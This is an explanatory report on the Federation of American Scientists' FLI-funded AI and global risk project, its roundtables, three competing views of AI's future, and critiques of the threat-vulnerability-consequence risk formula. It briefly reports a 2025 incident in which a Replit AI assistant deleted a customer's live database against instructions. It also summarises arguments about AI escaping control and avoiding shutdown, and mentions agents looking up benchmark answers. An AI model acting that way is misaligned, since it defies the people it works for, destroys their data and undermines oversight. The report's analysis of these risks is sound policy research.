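# The Federation of American Scientists' AI x Global Risk Nexus Project

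## The project, its funder and what it published

The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project was a policy study of how artificial intelligence changes the risk of nuclear war, biological attack, cyberattack and military conflict, and of whether AI systems could become a threat themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington, ran it with $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. FAS held roundtables with experts in 2025 and 2026 and summarized the discussions in six workshop memos. It ended the project in May 2026 with a final report, *Converging Risks*.

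Angela Kellett, of FAS's communications staff, stated the project's central claim in a retrospective, *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), writing that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist." A language model increases the speed and scale of fraud, for instance, by letting a swindler produce tens of thousands of personalised scam emails in minutes. Risks interact when trouble in one field spreads to another. For example, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim write in the project's booklet for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), that even a limited cyberattack can cascade through connected systems and, when the stakes are high, make governments more likely to misread events and escalate.

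The claim does not quite cover everything the project discussed. One roundtable dealt partly with AI systems escaping human control, a danger that did not exist before AI. Kellett's wording allows for this danger (AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk"), and Reddie, Stephenson and Lim treat it separately, as a possible new risk.

Some terms recur in nearly everything FAS published. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. FAS wrote that by May 2026 the leading ones could write and debug software, analyse technical material and help plan scientific work in many steps, though unevenly. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal. Dual-use means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program can help someone repair it or break in. Model weights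 are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who has them can copy or alter the model, so the experts FAS invited worried about their theft.

### The two organisations

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and it took its present name the next year. The founders held that people with technical training have a duty to ensure their work benefits humankind. FAS still runs a Nuclear Information Project, but it now also works on climate, energy and government capacity. Its Global Risk Program, which ran the AI project, deals with events that could permanently cripple humanity, from nuclear war to the impact of a large near-Earth object. Jon Wolfsthal, then the program's director, led the project at first. By March 2026 he had left the post and Lim was in charge. Stephenson, who works on AI policy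 at FAS, wrote much of the preparatory material. Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, joined as senior adviser.

FLI was founded in 2014. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, signed by AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It also makes grants, publishes an AI Safety Index and writes policy papers for legislators. In December 2026, FLI's home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a button marked "Take action". FAS describes itself as nonpartisan and evidence-based, whereas FLI is openly an advocate, though it also does research.

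### From the grant to the final report

FAS announced the grant on 11 September 2024, in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). It planned 18 months of workshops, directed research, fellowships and "policy sprints", ending with a global summit in Washington. FLI's record of the grant, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025), gives the same sum and purpose.

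At the first roundtable, on 27 February 2025, thirty people spent a day discussing AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems for detecting an attack, deciding what to do and sending orders. FAS reported on it in June in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), and a biology roundtable took place the same month. FAS's page for the whole series, *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025), is dated 14 July 2025. On 17 July, about 50 people met at the National Press Club to discuss cybersecurity. On 18 September, about 80 came to the US Capitol for a session on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. FAS also held a reception on military uses of AI, for which *Artificial Intelligence and Military Integration Reception* records 67 guests.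 The series returned to nuclear weapons on 10 February 2026, when more than 60 people discussed what the nuclear age can teach about AI and where AI might lower nuclear risk.

Most of the memos came out well after the meetings. FAS published the military memo in December 2025, those on biology, cybersecurity and AGI in January 2026, and the second nuclear memo in March. The field can change a lot in half a year. Participants at the cybersecurity roundtable discussed research in which the best AI agents completed hour-long software tasks half the time, and *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) adds that agents' performance had kept improving rapidly since then. Each memo is therefore best read as a record of what informed people thought when they met.

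The global summit became two events on 20 May 2026. In the afternoon, FAS held a four-hour forum for policymakers. *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) lists its speakers, almost all from American institutions. In the evening, FAS presented the final report to more than 200 guests at a gala in the International Spy Museum. According to a press release from FAS (2026), it also gave awards there to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the campaigner Sneha Revanur, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. Kellett's retrospective followed on 21 August.

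### What roundtables can establish

FAS describes its method in an appendix to the final report. It held six roundtables, six briefings for policymakers and their offices, and one press briefing. More than 300 people from government, universities, AI companies, philanthropy and civil society attended the workshops. FAS thought nuclear, biological, cyber and AI specialists were each working on their own part of the problem without a common language. It wanted to bring them together, but did not aim for consensus.

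The procedure for most of the roundtables can be pieced together from the memos. Participants received short background papers in advance, then heard and questioned panels of specialists. Members of Congress spoke at some of the events. Afterwards FAS staff wrote a summary headed "What We Heard" and added a list of policy options, noting that participants had not necessarily endorsed them. The AGI session ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. FAS calls its account of that session, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a "curated interpretation".

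That phrase accurately describes the whole series. FAS staff decided which remarks to keep and how to group them. They write that participants "broadly agreed" or that "several speakers" warned of something, but they give no counts, so a reader cannot tell how many participants dissented. The policy options come from both the discussion and FAS's "subsequent analysis", and the memos do not separate the two.

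The project's documents also contain a few slips, which don't alter any findings but make the record harder to check. The introductory page of the AGI memo mistakenly describes the biology roundtable. The appendix to the final report lists a sixth roundtable on "cross-domain" risk, while the sixth memo concerns the nuclear meeting of February 2026. FAS may have given one event two names.

Still, a well-chosen group can establish some things. Officials from the executive branch and people from Congress attended the first roundtable, and nobody there knew of any agreed US guidance for judging proposals to bring AI into NC3. That is decent evidence that no such guidance was in general use, though the meeting was unclassified and a secret document could exist. Agreement between professions also carries some weight. If cybersecurity practitioners and AI researchers, who tend to disagree about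 how fast AI will change things, both say that government lacks the staff to judge AI companies' claims, that view probably doesn't just reflect the habits of one profession.

Roundtables cannot measure effects such as how much AI helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work. That takes an experiment in which some novices get the AI and others get only the ordinary internet, so that their results can be compared. Experts at a roundtable can only report such experiments to one another or guess at the result. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim concede the wider difficulty in the booklet, naming the "limited empirical evidence available to guide decision-making" as a central problem for policymakers. FAS nonetheless presents the final report as an "evidence-based foundation". That description is fair where the report relies on published research, which it cites throughout, but less so where it relies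 on what participants said.

The attendees were not a representative sample, since people who accept an invitation to discuss AI and global risk presumably already think the subject matters. Of the 300 or more who attended, 64 agreed to let FAS print their names. Seven of those give their affiliation as RAND, the research organisation, and four as the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit in the same field. Many of the rest work at other think tanks. None names a frontier AI company as an employer, although FAS says that staff of such companies took part. The named attendees may differ from the unnamed ones, perhaps because company employees are less free to lend their names, so the list is weak evidence about the whole group. It does suggest that the assumptions a reader should watch for are mostly those of Washington policy research.

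FAS's memos contain no figures for how many people hold a particular view. A survey can produce such figures because it puts the same questions to every respondent, and with a sound sample it can also be used to estimate how common the view is among people who were not asked. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology and FLI carried out among national security practitioners.

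### How independent was it?

FLI both funded the project and took part in it. FAS convened the roundtables "in partnership with" FLI, whose lead on AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, wrote two of the pre-reads. One, for the cybersecurity roundtable, was about protecting model weights. The other was the first pre-read for the biology roundtable and covered how to conceive and frame the risks, according to the biology memo (FAS, 2026). A framing paper is influential because it can shape how everyone at the meeting understands the problem. Chaudhry was also on the programme of the May forum, and FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said in the press release that the window for sensible guardrails was "closing quickly".

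FLI had also taken a position beforehand. On its *AI Convergence* page, it argues that AI can amplify the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies, and it offers policy papers on these subjects from 2023 and 2024. The project's central claim is similar, so a sceptic can say that FLI paid for a study of a thesis it already held, and that the study supported that thesis.

The memos and the final report carry the same disclaimer, which states that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of funders or participants. The disclaimer establishes who is responsible for the text, but not whether FLI staff commented on drafts or helped choose the guests. The text itself is better evidence of FLI's influence, and much of it does not read like a funder's brief. In the cybersecurity memo, FAS reported that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental,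 not transformative", a finding that an advocacy group would be unlikely to ask for. Stephenson wrote all the pre-reads for the AGI session. He presented the case that AI will spread slowly, like electricity, alongside the case for an imminent leap. He also listed Aguirre's proposal to build AI tools instead of AGI as one of five grand strategies, which included government-backed projects to build AGI. For the last nuclear roundtable, FAS turned to two outside scholars, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Austin Long of MIT, and reprinted their papers in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The main recommendations of the final report do not include a pause in AI development, the demand that made FLI famous.

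FAS gives the sceptics only a limited place, though. Its final report describes the view that AI is mostly hype, then analyses global risk "largely" through two other views, which treat AI as either a powerful but ordinary technology or a path to autonomous systems. FAS says it chose these because they make questions of global risk "most visible". That is true, but someone who thinks the risks are overstated would see the choice as convenient for FAS.

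FLI seems to have influenced the choice of subject and the framing of the biology discussion more than the conclusions. FAS has had its own reasons to worry about dangerous technology since 1945. Because the two organisations' views overlap, their agreement should not count as two independent opinions, though the overlap does not make the claims wrong.

By early December 2026, no independent review of *Converging Risks* seems to have appeared; the material circulating online was FAS's own, plus a repost of its press release. Reporters from Axios and Bloomberg were on the gala programme, but as host and moderator rather than to cover the work. Michael Hirsh's Politico article *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) did quote Wolfsthal on the lack of standing Pentagon guidance about AI in nuclear command, the same gap that participants had pointed to at the first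 roundtable.

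## Three views of where AI is heading

What a government should do about AI depends partly on what it expects AI to become. If AI is mostly hype (a "mirage"), officials should police false claims. If it will spread slowly through hospitals, firms and armies ("normal technology"), they should prepare those institutions. If it may soon act on its own ("autonomous power"), they should worry about who can control it. FAS uses these labels for the three expectations that open its final report. It adds that the groups are not rigid and that many people's views span more than one.

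### Mirage

People in the mirage camp expect the limits of current systems to last. In their view, AI only looks general because companies game benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models), show off selected successes and sell to customers who readily imagine a mind behind fluent text. They see the only actors as the developers, investors, officials and users who project extraordinary powers onto a limited product. FAS calls such a product a "charismatic technology", a phrase from a 2015 paper by Morgan Ames.

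The camp compares AI with cryptocurrencies, which drew huge speculation but found few socially valuable uses, and with AI's own past, in which bold promises repeatedly ended in disappointment and funding cuts. It cites failed deployments and the doubtful profits of AI companies as evidence. It puts the risk of waste first. A bubble draws money from better uses and builds pressure to deploy systems before they are ready, while officials preoccupied with superintelligence neglect fraud, bias and products that don't work.

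FAS assembled this position from several writers, including the project's senior adviser, Andrew Reddie, who wrote *The LLM Mirage* (2026) with Ritwik Gupta. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi come close to the position when they discuss AGI, complaining that its prophets treat it less as a technology than as what the investor Marc Andreessen called "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

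### Normal technology

The second view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

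They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion occurs as people and organisations change their habits to use the products. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other two. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

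Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to help warn the doctor.

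In this view, the actor is a person working with AI, or a firm or ministry that reorganises itself around AI. FAS lists the main risks as systems that fail outside the pilot project, automation bias (people accepting a machine's output when they should question it), unequal adoption between countries, and new abilities for unskilled attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophe.

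### Autonomous power

People in the autonomous-power camp think AI systems may become actors themselves, with abilities and aims that no longer follow directly from what their makers intended. They expect very rapid change within years, and doubt that even well-meaning developers could control systems far more capable than people. They consider steam and electricity poor comparisons, and instead compare AI to biological evolution, pandemics and encounters with unfamiliar kinds of intelligence.

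*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this could happen. Its scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its researchers make progress on algorithms 50% faster than they would without AI. By January 2027 a better model has tripled their pace. Each model speeds up the development of the next, and during 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at every task. The scenario allows for limits to this acceleration. According to *AI 2027*, if AI made research 100 times faster, work that would have taken five to ten years would take 18 to 37 days, after which progress would run into the same physical limits.

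*AI 2027* is not quite a forecast, since the AI Futures Project considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but its median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that a vague story is more likely to come true, while a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's expected dates had become slightly earlier again by the middle of the year. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who were more independent, studied the group's models before publication and thought the scenario far-fetched. A year later, they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

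The camp relies on such trends and on a theoretical argument that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help a system achieve almost any ambitious goal. Its main concerns are loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands. Many members think even a small chance of human extinction would justify making these risks the top priority.

### Capability and reliability

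FAS describes the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems no harder to a person. It also describes a "capability–reliability gap", where a model can do a task but not consistently enough for anyone to depend on it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and in files, and on 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

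They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half scores 0. The overall reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness (coping with rewording and faults) and predictability (identifying answers that are likely to be wrong). The researchers kept safety separate because averaging would hide rare disasters.

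The results are on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The least accurate model solved 16.7% of the tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability. The most accurate solved 80.0% and scored 0.85. Even that model scored only 0.85 for getting the same outcome each time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly one task in five.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. Between those two models, the failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

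There are other reasons for caution. Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading advocates of the normal-technology view, both worked on the study, although the team fixed its measures before running the experiments so that its expectations could not influence the choice. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. The team had to correct its consistency formula after outsiders spotted a mistake, and had to stop agents from looking up answers online. All three companies have since released stronger models.

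Better models may close the gap by themselves, since a model that never fails is also perfectly reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept the logic of this objection in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the study, but think models that good are far off. They would want AI acting alone in high-stakes settings to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before they stopped caring how it fails.

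### Why the camps disagree

In 2025, an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, despite instructions forbidding it. People from the three camps could agree on what happened and still draw different lessons from it. FAS traces such differences to six disagreements.

The three camps disagree about agency. If an AI assistant deleted a customer's live data against orders, the mirage camp would blame the company for selling an unfinished product. People who think AI is normal would ask why the customer's set-up allowed the deletion, and the autonomous-power camp would notice that a system had acted against its orders. The first camp analyzes the market for AI products, the second the workplace in which the assistant operated, and the third the model. FAS remarks that people who disagree in this way may all be right, but about different objects.

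Expectations about AI also depend on the reference class, the set of past cases people compare it to. Before looking at much evidence about AI itself, someone who starts with cryptocurrencies will expect a crash, and someone who starts with electricity will expect decades of adjustment.

The camps also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some analysts extend the trend in benchmark scores, while others trust records of failed projects and slow adoption. A third group relies on thought experiments, because there might be no direct evidence of a catastrophe until it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probabilities often attached to these thought experiments. They argue that insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past ones, but AI disasters have no comparable record and no exact model, so experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust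 any particular figure, but it does not show that the risk is small.

The views also differ on pace. If diffusion sets the speed of change, a leap in ability matters less than the years organisations need to absorb it, but if AI speeds up AI research, the leap itself could bring drastic change. Finally, people mean different things by "safety". After the Replit incident, an engineer concerned with accidents would add backups and a confirmation step. A security specialist would check whether an intruder could trigger the same deletion, and a researcher worried about misaligned AI would want to know why the model didn't follow its instructions.

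Some of these six are easier to resolve than others. Nobody will ever prove that electricity is the right comparison, but pace can be observed, and a clear answer about it would probably shift opinions on agency too.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers cannot wait for the camps to agree. FAS calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may lock in weak or misdirected rules, but if it waits, dangerous systems may already have spread. Jagged performance makes the choice harder, because a jump in test scores may have little practical effect, and a failed product may be poor evidence of the underlying trend.

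One response to this disagreement is to prefer measures that would help whichever camp is right. FAS thinks all three could support better testing, more openness about what models can do, and government staff who understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar list but warn that compromise has limits. For example, publishing a model's weights spreads defensive tools and weakens monopolies, which helps if AI is a normal technology, but publishing them would be reckless if a future model could escape human control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to reverse course.

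FAS suggests five questions to bring out the assumptions behind a proposal. Licensing is a useful test because it would require a company to get government permission before building or releasing a frontier model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body in 2023. In the table, the normal-technology answers are based on Narayanan and Kapoor's writings, and the others are inferred from FAS's description of each camp.

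| FAS's question | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the relevant actor? | AI companies, and officials who believe their claims | People and organisations that use the model, whom a developer's licence does not reach | The developer and, increasingly, the model |
| What arguments, evidence and comparisons does the proposal rely on? | Sales talk and benchmark scores, as in earlier AI booms | A poor comparison with nuclear weapons, which need scarce uranium; AI has no such bottleneck | Rapid trends, and theory about systems that pursue goals |
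| Which risk or opportunity does it focus on? | A distant danger, while fraud and faulty products continue | Misuse, at the cost of less competition and a single point of failure | Loss of control over a model |
| What evidence would change the answer? | Models that work dependably outside demonstrations | Attackers gaining more from AI than defenders, with no other remedy | A long stall in progress, or a proven method of control |
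| Will it arrive in time, and can anyone speed it up? | Yes, if agencies record how well the AI they buy performs | Often, since adoption is slow, and incident reporting would help; for misuse, build defences now | Perhaps not, so license first and test models inside the companies |

The exercise shows which findings would require each side to give way. A supporter of licensing who cannot name any finding that would make a licence unnecessary is not really responding to evidence, nor is an opponent who cannot name one that would make it necessary. But none of the five questions covers whether a proposal would work or what burdens it would impose, which are Kapoor and Narayanan's main objections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that openly available models trail the best ones by months at most, so a licence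 would gain little time unless the government also restricted open models. They also argue that it would burden companies for harms that other people might commit.

A supporter of licensing could reply that a few months are valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think testing before release can give defenders time to prepare. And if AI is speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months might become much more valuable than it is now. So the argument over licences depends largely on the disagreement about pace, which the questions reveal, and partly on enforcement, which they don't cover. A sixth question, about what would happen if people evaded the rule, would improve the list.

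### How well the scheme holds up

Events have supported FAS's decision to set the mirage view largely aside, at least regarding that camp's forecast that AI's limits would last. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems written for that year's contest. Companies can game benchmarks, but researchers at Princeton University ran their own tests, blocked the ways they had found for agents to look up answers, and still saw a noticeable jump in accuracy from the newest models they tried in 2026.

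The mirage camp's warnings have held up better than its forecast. An army that buys an early-warning system on the strength of a sales demonstration creates a global risk if the system doesn't work. FAS's analysis loses less than one might expect by setting the mirage view aside, because it still covers much of this concern. FAS discusses brittle systems as part of the normal-technology view and wants agencies to be able to check companies' claims for themselves.

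FAS applies the normal-technology view to intelligence and military decisions, although Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. Extending the view this way is reasonable, since armies are slow institutions too. But the evidence about factories and hospitals does not necessarily apply to them, because fear of a rival could make a government adopt a system that a hospital would reject.

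The camps are also not mutually exclusive. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. In their reply to him, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their two arguments are separate, because slow adoption protects jobs but an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. The label "normal" can also be very broad. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. The writer questions whether that would be normal.

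Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the autonomous-power camp mainly on whether more capable AI would also gain dangerous power. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable without limit, but they think people can still use audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to keep it from gaining such power. Members of the other camp doubt that these barriers would hold against a far more capable system, so they want to make sure of its aims first.

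The economic record so far does little to decide between the normal-technology view and *AI 2027*, because the two diverge mainly after late 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's 2026 observation that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. The normal-technology view predicts these conditions, but they hardly count against *AI 2027*, in which AI has only begun to take some jobs by late 2026 while creating others, and bureaucracy slows its adoption by the Pentagon.

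Success in mathematics is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier explanation of why AI advances fastest where it can try many times and mistakes do little harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of driving as fast. Nobody can safely go through thousands of nuclear crises or drug trials either.

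They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance decides so much in politics that skilled people already forecast about as well as possible. This prediction is easier to score than their others because people and AI systems can answer the same questions in forecasting tournaments. A clear, lasting lead for AI would count against it.

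Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research would separate the camps better. One common measure of progress is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation group METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had doubled about every seven months for six years. Faster doubling would fit the loop described in *AI 2027*, but it could also come from extra computing power or human ideas, so the rate alone would not show the cause. A more direct test is to compare the progress researchers make in a week with AI to what they would have made without it, as the scenario itself does.

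## Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

People who disagree about where AI is heading can still break a particular danger into the same parts. In its final report, FAS does this with a formula that is common in American national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in technology, institutions or oversight that lets a threat succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. In an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, the threat is a gang that wants a ransom, the vulnerability may be old software, and the consequence includes patients who go untreated.

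FAS further divides threat into Intent × Capability. A gang that wants to attack hospitals but cannot write or buy the software to do so is not a threat, and neither is a skilled programmer with no wish to do harm. FAS expects AI to affect both factors. It can increase capability by helping people run more operations at once, sift more data and tailor messages to their targets. It can also make intent harder to judge. Once an army has delegated decisions to software, its rivals may be unable to tell whether an action was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

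### From floods to terrorism

The method was in use before it was applied to terrorism. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), perhaps its earliest use was in forecasting floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century.

The Department of Homeland Security, set up after the attacks of September 2001, had to divide counterterrorism grants among states and cities. According to the National Research Council, officials at first more or less equated a place's risk with its population. Later they added scores for threat, vulnerable infrastructure and population density, and eventually they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. If officials add the scores, a large city that nobody wants to attack still ranks high, but if they multiply them, a factor near zero brings the whole risk down. *Definition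 of Risk*, part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) training material, calls this formula "a widely used approach". FAS also presents it in the project's booklet for policymakers (2026).

Henry Willis and three colleagues at RAND gave the formula an exact meaning in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). They defined each factor for one target, one type of attack and one period, such as a radiological attack on a city's football stadium within a year:

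- Threat is the probability that the attack occurs.
- Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it occurs.
- Consequence is the expected damage, given that the attack occurs and does damage.

The product of threat, vulnerability and consequence is the expected damage per year. Suppose a target faces a 0.2 chance of attack each year, an attack has a 0.1 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. The expected toll is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year. Guards who halve the chance of success would reduce the toll to 10, as would doctors who save half of the victims. In FAS's view, AI could raise all three factors at once, and because the factors multiply, a 26% increase in each would double the risk.

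### Polio, arms control and NotPetya

FAS illustrates the factors with three cases. One is polio, which once spread widely through populations with little protection against it. Vaccination made people less vulnerable and gave the virus fewer chances to spread, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists.

In nuclear arms control, governments reduced risk while their rivals remained armed and hostile. Hotlines and agreed procedures for early warning made each side less vulnerable to misreading the other. Treaties limited the size of arsenals, and so the possible consequences of a war. FAS describes this as a Cold War example. The treaty it names, New START, dates from 2010, but earlier treaties worked the same way.

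The factors moved the other way with NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017. It spread automatically between connected systems, disrupted organisations far beyond its original target, and did damage estimated at more than $10 billion. Attackers' tools had become easier to get, and many organisations had left old weaknesses unrepaired. Repairing those weaknesses or separating the networks would have reduced the damage even if nobody had stopped the attackers.

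These cases illustrate the formula but do not test it, since FAS puts no numbers on the factors. The polio case also suggests a problem with treating vulnerability and threat as separate factors, because vaccination lowered both together.

### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors vary independently. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one milder and one harsher:

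| | Chance of attack | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder world | 0.1 | 0.05 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Harsher world | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1,500 | 67.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 35 |

The three factors have the same averages as in the earlier example, so multiplying them again gives 20 deaths a year. The true expected toll is 35. The product of the averages is too low because high values of the factors coincide. It would be too high if high values of one factor coincided with low values of another, for instance if attacks were most likely where they would do least harm.

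Analysts who follow the RAND definitions strictly avoid this error, because the definitions make each factor conditional on the one before. An attack is three times as likely in the harsher world, so if one occurs, the chance that the world is the harsher one is three in four. The chance of success given an attack is therefore 0.125, not 0.1. By the same reasoning, a successful attack kills 1,400 people on average, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 0.125 × 1,400, or 35. The error returns when separate teams estimate the factors and someone multiplies their averages.

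AI could easily cause this kind of correlation. If progress is slow, attackers gain little, institutions have time to repair their weaknesses, and failures may stay local. If progress is fast, all three factors may get worse together. A policymaker who doesn't know how fast progress will be and multiplies middling estimates of the three factors will understate the average risk.

### The critics

Correlation was one of several objections that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He also argued that analysts cannot simply add up the risks they calculate for separate targets. The RAND monograph gives the example of a nuclear attack on a city, which would change the risk to every other target within reach of the explosion. Cox thought the numbers for each factor were inherently subjective and ambiguous. He added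 that risk scores cannot show where to spend money, since a large risk may be expensive to reduce. Willis and his colleagues had also noted that even if New York faces more risk than Des Moines, money might buy more safety in Des Moines.

Terrorists also differ from storms in that they plan. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which a terrorist learns how analysts have ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. He avoids the top two because he expects strong defences, and the bottom two because he expects them to fail. He picks the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

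Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another example, a group can attack either of two cities. Both sides initially believe that an attack has a 30% chance of success on city A and a 60% chance on city B, and that a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 in whichever is attacked. City B looks like the obvious target, so under the formula the defender should protect B.

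But suppose the group can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and attacks A instead if it would not. Protecting only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting both saves 0.6 × 800,000 lives in B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 in A, or 576,000 in all. If the group can learn little in advance, concentrating on B is better. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker may discover, which the formula does not include.

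Cox proposed modelling how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that does best after that response. This requires the defender to know what the attacker wants and knows. When the defender lacks that knowledge, Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest.

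The National Research Council was more moderate. Its committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to organise information, but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Unlike storms, terrorists look for poorly defended targets, so weaker defences also make an attack more likely. Conditional probabilities can capture such correlations, but they less easily capture how attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. The committee urged the department to write Risk = f(T, V, C) instead, meaning that risk depends on the three factors in a way analysts still have to work out.

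It also found that officials sometimes multiplied the factors and sometimes added them. In some grant programmes they had cut the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on guesswork. But when the factors are simply multiplied, halving that weight shrinks every city's score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The National Research Council judged that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, were adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity.

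### What a heuristic can still decide

FAS cites both Cox's paper and the council's review, warns that the factors are not always independent, and calls the formula "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". But it still writes the formula with a multiplication sign, which the council had advised the department to drop sixteen years earlier.

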